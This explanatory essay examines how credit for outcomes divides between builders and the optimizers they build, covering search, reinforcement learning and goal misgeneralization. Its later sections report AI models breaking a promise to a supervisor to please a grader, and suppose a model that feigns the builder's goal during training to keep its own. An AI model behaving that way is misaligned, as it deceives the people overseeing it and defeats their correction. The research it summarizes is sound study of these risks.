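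Brain size and brain design interact as well. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky argues that if better neural algorithms had made extra neurons less useful, selection would have shrunk the brain to save energy. The brain grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made a larger brain more worthwhile. In his business analogy, the value of an innovation depends on the size of the company that uses it. An innovation that costs $1 million and improves every process by 1% is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company.

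Yudkowsky's concern is whether similar gains could happen again, which can't be determined by dividing credit for past gains. If the ability to pass on any knowledge at all produced most of the human advantage, communication would deserve a lot of credit for the past, but improving it further might achieve little. Or humans might be only 1% of the way past that threshold, with most of the benefit still to come.

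If credit follows search, much of it goes to earlier people, who left the results of their searching in books, tools and methods. An engineer, for example, can look up the strength of an alloy instead of repeating the tests. Neither the astronauts' brains nor natural selection gets most of the credit.

### Stored search and direct search

*Stored search* is search done in advance and kept as structure, such as an engineer's table of alloys, so that the user need not repeat it. *Direct search* compares options when the problem arises. The AI researcher Beren, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls these amortized and direct optimization. "Amortized" means that the work of searching is spread over many uses.

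For a situation x, a direct optimizer considers possible answers y and picks

y* = the y with the highest score(x, y)

An amortized optimizer learns a function f from many past situations and their solutions by adjusting its parameters until its answers are close to those solutions. Given a new situation x, it calculates f(x), and may do so without evaluating any alternatives.

Suppose that learning f takes 1,000,000 units of computation, each use of f then takes 1 unit, and a direct search would take 101. Learning f saves 100 units per use, so the savings equal the initial computation after 10,000 uses. This creates a problem for dividing credit by the amount of searching, because the builder's computation per use depends on how often the system runs. It comes to 1,000,000 units if the system runs once and 1 unit if it runs a million times, even though each answer is the same.

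| System | Search done in advance | Search done on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The engineer compared designs | None |
| Knee-jerk reflex | Selection among animals with different nervous systems | None |
| Trained policy | Training adjusted the parameters over many examples | Usually none |
| Chess planner that knows only the rules | Programmers chose the search method | The program compares possible lines of play |

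One way to place a system in this table is to check whether more time improves its response. An extra minute doesn't help a thermostat or a reflex, but a planner usually does better because it can examine more possibilities. Many systems fall in between, and *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, another writer's summary of the essay, recommends treating the two kinds as ends of a spectrum. People follow habits when a task is familiar and plan when it is new and important enough. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, a fixed switch stores the result of earlier search, while an open switch leaves the search to the organism.

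### Playing Go with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, combines the two kinds of search. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search then uses these suggestions to explore continuations before the program chooses a move. DeepMind tested the network alone by having it play whichever move it rated most likely.

The complete program had an Elo rating of 5,185, and the network alone had 3,055. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so a lead of 2,130 corresponds to odds of more than 200,000 to 1. Removing the tree search greatly weakened the program, but removing the network would have done so too. Crazy Stone, an older program that combined tree search with much cruder knowledge of Go, had a rating of about 1,900.

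These ratings can't give shares of credit, partly because Elo measures only differences between players and has no natural zero. The "network alone" also retains the results of millions of searches done in training, when AlphaGo Zero ran a tree search before every move of its games against itself and the network learned to predict the moves the search selected. Those searches used earlier versions of the same network, so separating search done in training from search done during play doesn't separate the builder's contribution from that of the system it built.

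In 2021, Andy Jones measured how far training, the search done in advance, could replace search during play. He trained AlphaZero-style programs to play the board game Hex on boards of several sizes, varying the amount of computation used for training and for search during play. Programs with ten times as much training computation needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

This is an exchange rate between training and search, and it is useful for someone deciding where to spend money. If a program will play only a few games, it may be cheaper to train it less and let it search more. But the rate compares the effects of further increases and doesn't divide the strength that a program already has. Training doesn't deserve slightly more than half the credit just because a tenfold increase in training is worth slightly more than a tenfold increase in search.

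### Removing most of the learning from a learner

In *meta-learning*, an outer loop trains a neural network on many small tasks so that an inner loop can quickly adapt it to a new one. In 2019, Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues tested how much the inner loop contributes in MAML, a well-known meta-learning method. In one test, the network saw one labeled picture from each of five unfamiliar categories and had to sort new pictures into those categories. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

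With the full inner loop, the network was right about 47% of the time. When the researchers let the inner loop adjust only the final layer, accuracy was still about 46%. They then removed the inner adjustments at test time and classified each picture by comparing the network's representation of it with those of the five labeled examples. Accuracy was about 48%. When they used the same comparison with a random network instead of the one the outer loop had trained, accuracy was only about 33%.

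The removal test clearly showed that nearly all the useful learning had happened in advance and that the inner loop was mostly redundant. But the experiment didn't remove everything that happened on the spot. The comparison still used the five labeled pictures, and without the labels no method could have done better than 20%. The new categories also consisted of the same kind of everyday photographs as the training categories, so the inner loop might deserve more credit on tasks for which the stored features were less suitable.

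### Replacing the end of an evolutionary search

Evolutionary coding agents are a more recent hybrid. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the system keeps the promising programs for further changes. The language model supplies stored knowledge, and the evolutionary loop searches for a solution to the problem at hand. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) records 121 such runs on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming.

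To see what the later stages contributed on the mathematical tasks, they took programs from the middle of a run and replaced the rest of the evolutionary search with a simple tuner, which had 24 tries and could change only the numerical constants. The tuner improved 22 of 36 programs. They compared the result with the run's final best score in 15 cases, and it matched or beat that score in 13. In the most extreme case, the full run reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

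Compared with a good tuner, late evolutionary search therefore deserves little credit on these tasks. But the tuner is itself a search, and it started from structures that the earlier part of the run had found. The result shows that one search can replace another, but it doesn't show how to divide the score between the language model and the search as a whole.

Pelleriti and colleagues also went back to 36 moments when a run had set a new best score and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but typically recovered 76% of its score. They drew on the same stored knowledge as the original, and the prompt included the search's progress up to that point. The model could therefore already produce much of each breakthrough, and luck contributed some of the rest.

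Their records also show why the amount of searching is a poor measure of credit. A search that keeps repeating itself does a lot of work without getting closer to a solution, and in a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the system added were exact copies of lines it had previously deleted.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning or bring it out?

The largest current dispute of this kind concerns language models that reason before they answer. Developers first pretrain a base model to predict huge amounts of text. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Models usually score much better afterwards. The dispute is over whether reinforcement learning teaches them to reason in new ways or makes them use abilities that pretraining had already stored.

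Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

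Suppose the base model solves problem A on 2% of attempts and problem B on 1%, while the trained model solves A on 60% and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 1.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the trained model is almost certain to solve A but still can't solve B, so it averages 50%, while the base model averages 96%.

Yue and colleagues found that on all their benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses didn't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning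 for 24 of them. They concluded that the training methods of the time made good reasoning more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning, and left some problems out of reach.

This comparison replaces reinforcement learning with many more attempts and a checker that recognizes the right one. A person with a single attempt and no checker gets much less from the base model. Reinforcement learning raises the chance of solving problem A from 2% to 60%, or by 4.9 bits, which is a substantial contribution even if the base model could already solve it occasionally.

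Whether a solution was "already there" is also a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random symbols would eventually spell out a correct solution if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. If only one text of 500 symbols counts as correct, and each symbol comes from a vocabulary of 100,000, finding it blindly would take about 8,300 bits. If a base model writes it once in 128 attempts, only 7 bits remain for reinforcement learning to add. Pretraining gets nearly all the credit when we count its contribution first, but the last 7 bits raise the success rate from one attempt in 128 to every attempt.

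A better description may be that reinforcement learning stores the results of a search. One reader of Beren's essay compared training a model on a reward with the alternative of generating many answers and keeping the best. The second method needs no further training but much more computation each time. The experiments by Yue and colleagues show something close to an exchange between these two, although an imperfect one, since the trained models lost some problems that repeated attempts could solve. (Training on a stronger model's answers did often expand what a model could solve, so the measure can detect an expansion when there is one.)

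### Replies and controlled studies

Several replies argued that the training had been too short or had used the wrong problems. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and reported that it succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed at every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the same side and proposes training on a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems.

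When a model fails every attempt at a problem, a larger number of attempts gives stronger evidence that it lacks the ability to solve it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain from training as new knowledge only if the base model finishes eight attempts at a problem and gets all of them wrong. Requiring finished attempts is sensible because a model may fail only because it reaches its output limit, and training can fix that without teaching it anything about the subject. By this standard, new knowledge was rare, and most of the improvement came from finishing and from answering more reliably. But a base model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight 66% of the time, so some of the gains counted as new knowledge could be abilities it already had.

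*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks inside the models by tracking features, which are recurring patterns in a network's internal activity. About 86% of the total increase in feature strength happened within the first 50 training steps, and the early changes mainly concerned the format of the answers. Longer training improved reasoning modestly. Disabling a few features associated with arithmetic greatly reduced the trained model's accuracy, but adding the same features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. These features therefore get a lot of credit if we remove them from the fully trained model, which amounts to adding them last, and very little if we add them to the base model first. The order mattered in the same way for the machine settings.

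Researchers can more easily tell what training added if they know exactly what the base model learned. In 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented a set of functions that transform strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for combining two functions. It became better at combining three or more, which it had not practiced, whereas training it to imitate correct solutions worked much less well. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability that wasn't stored in advance, in this case chaining functions, though that ability would be useless without the stored functions.

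*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) extends this approach by generating all the pretraining data from a known grammar, so a program can check every step of a solution. Researchers can then change the pretraining and see which strategies reinforcement learning can build from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tracks the probability of each possible move before and after training. This separates three cases that a final score would combine: training may strengthen a move the model already preferred, raise the probability of a correct move it rarely made, or reinforce a mistake.

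*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments that varied the mixture of pretraining data while keeping the later training the same. They showed fairly clearly that reinforcement learning tended to concentrate on patterns that the mixture had already produced, so the same later training had different effects on different base models. The contribution of reinforcement learning therefore depends on what pretraining made available and has no fixed size, though this doesn't show that pretraining deserves a larger share of the credit.

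### Networks that look ahead

So far we have assumed that we can tell whether a system searches when it acts. Beren thought that internal search would be hard for ordinary neural networks, because they perform a fixed number of steps and can't easily branch. Some readers disagreed, since nobody knows exactly what a network needs in order to search.

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of looking ahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. They studied the network without its usual tree search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Altering the activity associated with the squares of future moves changed the network's choice of present move, so the network was using this information.

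The table of stored and direct search would put this network with the trained policies, but it seems to do some of what a planner does. If so, credit for its move should go partly to training, which found the method of looking ahead, and partly to the network, which applied that method to a position that may be new. It is unclear how much of this is search, because following one good line two turns ahead is less than comparing many lines, and a network could have learned to do it only for familiar patterns.

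Extra time also helped a network that was given no planning procedure. Researchers at DeepMind trained a network with an internal loop to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and reported in 2019 that it solved more puzzles when they let it run for a few steps before its first move. The training was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from what the network did on the spot. The experiment measures only the benefit of those extra steps, not of all the computation the network does while playing.

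### Planners that something selected

A person who compares three routes to the airport is searching, but natural selection also searched among many kinds of brain before it produced one that could compare routes. If credit goes to whatever searched, both the person and natural selection qualify, so the proposal gives no way to choose between them. Some of the coding agents that Pelleriti and colleagues studied search at both levels within a single run, because they adjust their search strategy while searching for a program.

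If all the credit went to the last searcher, an engineer would get none once the thermostat they designed compared two settings. If it all went to the first searcher, natural selection would get the credit for every plan anyone has ever made. Dividing credit in proportion to computation would give a searcher more credit for wasting computation.

A more modest version of the proposal works better. For any particular choice, we can ask which process compared the options. Selection never compared the motorway with the coast road, so it gets credit for a brain that can compare routes but not for the comparison itself. The engineer compared thermostat designs, and selection compared ways of building dams through the survival and reproduction of the beaver's ancestors. These answers are informative even though we can't turn them into shares of credit for the outcome. The answer is less definite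 for a skilled driver who chooses the coast road out of habit, because the comparison may have happened years ago, on a different trip.

Even this version requires distinguishing the search process from what it searches for. Yudkowsky's essay ends with an AI system that can rewrite all of its own methods, including the ones it uses to find improvements, so no optimizing level is protected from change. If the system's fourth version designs its fifth, the fourth is the builder and the fifth is the built optimizer, but both are stages of one program. The search that improved the fifth version's planning may also have used the planning method it replaced.

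## Whose goal the outcome serves

Even when we know which level did the searching, we may not know whose goal the result served. An engineer may compare dozens of thermostat designs without caring how warm any particular room gets, because that goal belongs to whoever lives in the room. We can't determine whose goal was served by counting bits of optimization either. If a builder and the optimizer it built have different targets, the same outcome can be a success for one and a failure for the other.

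### One family, two scores

Suppose that, without contraception, a couple would be equally likely to have any number of children from zero to seven. They want two, prefer family sizes closer to two, and use contraception to stop there. By their own ranking, only one of the eight outcomes is at least as good as two children, so the result scores 3 bits. If we instead rank the outcomes by number of children, as a rough stand-in for what natural selection favors, six of the eight are at least as good, so the same result scores about 0.4 bits.

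Leaving the matter to chance would have scored about 1 bit on average by either target. Contraception therefore gains about 2 bits by the couple's target and loses about 0.7 by selection's. Other couples get other combinations:

| Children wanted | Children born | Bits by the couple's wishes | Bits by number of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
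| 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The third row matters when interpreting birth statistics. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that the world's birth rate has probably fallen below the level that keeps a population steady. This doesn't show that couples are getting what they want at selection's expense. Global Issues' *Young people value partnership and parenthood but barriers block their dreams* (2026) describes a United Nations survey of more than 108,000 adults under 40, which found that many young people value family life but face money and housing problems. A couple who want three children but can't afford any have met neither their own goal nor selection's.

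The number of children is also only a rough guide to the number of later descendants. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, a study of pre-industrial families, found a trade-off between having more children and having children who do well. It also cites research on men in New Mexico in the early 1990s, whose family sizes didn't maximize their descendants but did involve a trade-off between the number of children and the children's education and income. A parent who cares most about the children's prospects has yet another goal, and may achieve it with a small family.

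### When the targets agree

When a hungry person finds food, the outcome serves both the person's own goal and the one natural selection optimized for. The meal alone therefore can't show which goal the brain was pursuing.

Hubinger and colleagues give an artificial example in which pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will both press the button as often as they can, so nobody could distinguish them by watching.

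A brain's targets often agree with selection's, and this is no accident. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that selection saved brains a lot of computation by giving them goals, such as food and mating, that usually led to descendants. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, a calculation that pain makes unnecessary. The goal then, in a sense, stores the results of selection's search, so selection deserves some credit for a good choice of goal even if the brain does all the planning.

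### Looking for situations where they diverge

This suggests looking at situations where the two targets rank the possible outcomes differently, to see which ranking the actual outcome matches. A shop that sells diet drinks is one such situation for eating. The drinks satisfy a taste for sugar but provide almost none of the energy that made the taste useful to our ancestors.

Contraception separates the targets in the same way for sex. Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that the brain provides the pleasure of sex without checking whether it could lead to a child. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives) before the 20th century. An article in Discover notes that people also adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy, and concludes that the theory that the brain maximizes fitness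 is plainly wrong.

Many people want children very much, but *A lot of people want kids* argues that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. If people did, men would be eager to donate to sperm banks, which instead have to pay their donors. This is good evidence that brains don't maximize descendants, though a desire for children is clearly much closer to selection's target than a taste for sugar is.

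We may also be able to use the test to learn about situations where the targets agreed. *When parental care hurts* explains small modern families as a mismatch between our psychology and our surroundings. Our ancestors lived where children took few resources to raise, many died young, and education brought little return. All three conditions have since reversed, and the same psychology now leads to families too small to maximize fitness. If our ancestors' brains pursued much the same things as ours do, they probably weren't pursuing descendants either, even when our ancestors had many.

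### Mice, mazes and graders

Researchers can create such situations deliberately for trained systems. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, it has learned a stand-in for the training goal.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with a simulated mouse in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). During training, they rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese, which was usually in the top left corner of a maze. They call a maze "distinguishing" if a policy can be optimal for reaching the corner and still do badly at reaching the cheese. A maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, because any best route to the corner is also a best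 route to the cheese.

With ordinary training, the mouse tended to go to the corner in new mazes unless about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. Distinguishing mazes may not help when they are rare, because they have little effect on the average reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the mazes are distinguishing, a policy that always goes for the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can produce it.

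Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that favor mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result, which in effect makes finding divergences part of the training. In the corner task, all these methods produced mice that went for the cheese when only 1% of the original mazes were distinguishing. They were less reliable in a harder task with keys and chests, where the best possible result was hard to estimate.

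For language models, the two targets may belong to different builders: the people who want something, and the training process, which rewards whatever its grader scores highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these targets in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

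A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded. These versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would behave.

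The late version broke its promise in order to please the grader, which served the training process's target at the expense of the developers'. The mouse's run to an empty corner served neither target, since the researchers wanted it to reach the cheese and training rewarded it for doing so.

### Why a thermostat can only malfunction

An ordinary thermostat has no target apart from its engineer's. If the room is cold because a contact has corroded, the outcome is a failure by the engineer's target and a success by no other, so we just say the thermostat is broken. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes Saul Kripke's similar observation that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended.

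The mouse finds its way to the corner through mazes it has never seen, which is much better evidence of a target than the behavior of a thermostat beside a hot lamp. The thermostat could be described as pursuing a target of its own, 20 degrees at its sensor, while the rest of the room gets cold. But it can affect the sensor only by opening or closing a switch, and if we disconnect the heater, it won't use another source of heat.

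A simple device can acquire a new target without changing. Dennett describes a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Panama once minted quarter-balboas of the same size, weight and metal, so the machine would work equally well there. Accepting a quarter-balboa is an error in the United States but correct in Panama, where accepting an American quarter is the error. Similarly, a thermostat designed for bedrooms serves a gardener's target if the gardener installs it in a greenhouse, and its target is easy to change with the dial.

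### Dennett's robot

The robot in Dennett's best-known example is much harder to classify. Suppose someone wants to experience the 25th century and arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four hundred years, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed shelter couldn't move out of the way if somebody decided to build a freeway through it, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule.

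The robot has to find energy, anticipate danger and make its own plans, because nobody will be awake to direct it. It may compete with other robots for fuel or form alliances with them. It may spend a century on a foolish project, or another robot may persuade it to abandon its mission.

Many philosophers would say that the robot has no purposes of its own, only purposes derived from the sleeper's. Dennett argues that our purposes must then be derived in the same way. Richard Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes, and on this view selection built us to preserve genes, much as the sleeper built the robot to preserve the sleeper. We can still ignore that original purpose and adopt others, as the robot can. Dennett (1994) adds in *Postscript, 1994* that the underlying biology is uncontroversial, and that he was surprised philosophers dismissed the conclusion so readily.

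Dennett seems right about where our purposes came from, but that doesn't mean every success of ours belongs to our genes. By the same reasoning, the robot's successes would belong to the sleeper, and then to the sleeper's genes. But if the robot leaves the capsule in a ditch and devotes itself to another robot's cause, its success in that cause does nothing for the sleeper, no matter who designed its ability to plan.

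Dretske replied instead that an artifact could not have purposes of its own when it was created, but could acquire them by learning from its surroundings. The robot's early years might therefore matter more than its design. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that any line between the learning period and what follows would be arbitrary. Dennett added that if learning within one life can create purposes, so can the trial and error of natural selection over many lives. Dennett's objection is strong against treating learned purposes as a special kind, and it also suggests that inborn purposes can belong to an organism as fully as learned ones.

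### Functions inherited from a producer

The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a more exact account of how a purpose can pass from a producer to its product. Roughly, a thing has F as its *proper function* if either of these holds:

1. It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
2. It is the product of something that has F as a proper function and normally does F by making things like this.

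Under the first condition, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the genes for hearts spread. The second condition covers *derived* functions. A thermostat inherits the function of keeping rooms warm from the intention that led an engineer to make it. Users can pass on functions too. In an example from *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a screwdriver inherits the function of driving one particular screw from the intention of the person holding it. The occupant who sets the dial to 20 can presumably give the thermostat a function in the same way.

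On this account, a thing's function depends on its history, not its present behavior. A defective can opener has the function of opening cans even if it has never opened one. If a cosmic accident assembled an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump blood but would have no function, because it would have no history. Many people find this hard to accept. Millikan replies that looking and acting purposeful is only a sign of purpose, just as red litmus paper is only a sign of acid.

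A derived function can be entirely new. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff illustrates this with the dance honeybees use to direct each other to nectar. Selection gave bees a mechanism whose function is to produce a dance that matches the nectar's location, wherever it is. If the nectar is to the southeast today, the dance has the function of sending bees southeast, even if no earlier dance did. Roloff argues that human mechanisms for forming concepts can likewise produce a concept of democracy, which played no part in our evolution.

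Millikan also holds that conscious intentions have functions that match their contents. An intention to avoid pregnancy would then have the function of avoiding pregnancy, even though selection built the brain that formed it. So a purpose can derive from selection and still oppose what selection favors.

Philosophers disagree about whether such purposes are really inherited. Justin Garson proposes that selection within one lifetime can create functions directly. If a brain keeps some connections between neurons and loses others because of what they do, the surviving connections get functions of their own. Roloff replies that Millikan's derived functions already cover these cases. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) argues that an agent's intentions are purposeful in their own right and do not reduce to the biological functions of the neural mechanisms behind them. All three views allow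 the couple to have a purpose that selection doesn't share, so the choice between them matters more for explaining how that goal arose than for deciding whose goal an outcome served.

### Targets chosen afterwards

If we choose the target after seeing the outcome, any outcome counts as a success. A couple who wanted two children but accidentally had five would score 3 bits if we decided that the target was five. *Defining optimization* notes that one can describe any system's history as optimizing for exactly what happened. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap, which succeeds perfectly if the goal is to behave like a bottle cap.

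We therefore need evidence of the target that doesn't come from the outcome. A couple can say beforehand how many children they want, an engineer can write a specification, and programmers can show us the reward they used in training. The kind of history Millikan describes can give evidence of what something is for, though not of what it now pursues. We can guess a trained policy's target from its behavior in some mazes and check the guess in others.

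Correctly predicting a system's behavior may not identify its target. Hubinger, in an interview on the podcast AXRP, points out that a system with an internal objective can behave just like one that follows a collection of rules of thumb in familiar situations. A system that knows it is in training may also pursue the builder's target temporarily so that training won't change its own. Højmark and colleagues did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt, partly because models can recognize such a prompt as a test. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice.

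Selection's target is uncertain for a different reason. Unlike an engineer, selection doesn't represent a target, as Dennett stresses, so "number of descendants" is our summary of which variants tend to spread. It isn't obvious whether to count children, great-grandchildren or copies of genes in relatives. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* mentions several theoretical studies of whether low fertility could be advantageous in the long run, and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists whether it is adaptive as an unresolved question. If families of two left the most descendants after ten generations, the couple's family would get 3 bits by selection's target too, instead of 0.4.

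The fact that an outcome served a party's goal also doesn't show how much of the work that party did. A farmer who hopes for rain and gets it has done nothing to cause it. If the sleeper wakes up unharmed in 2401, the outcome serves the sleeper's goal, but the robot found the fuel and avoided the freeways for four hundred years.
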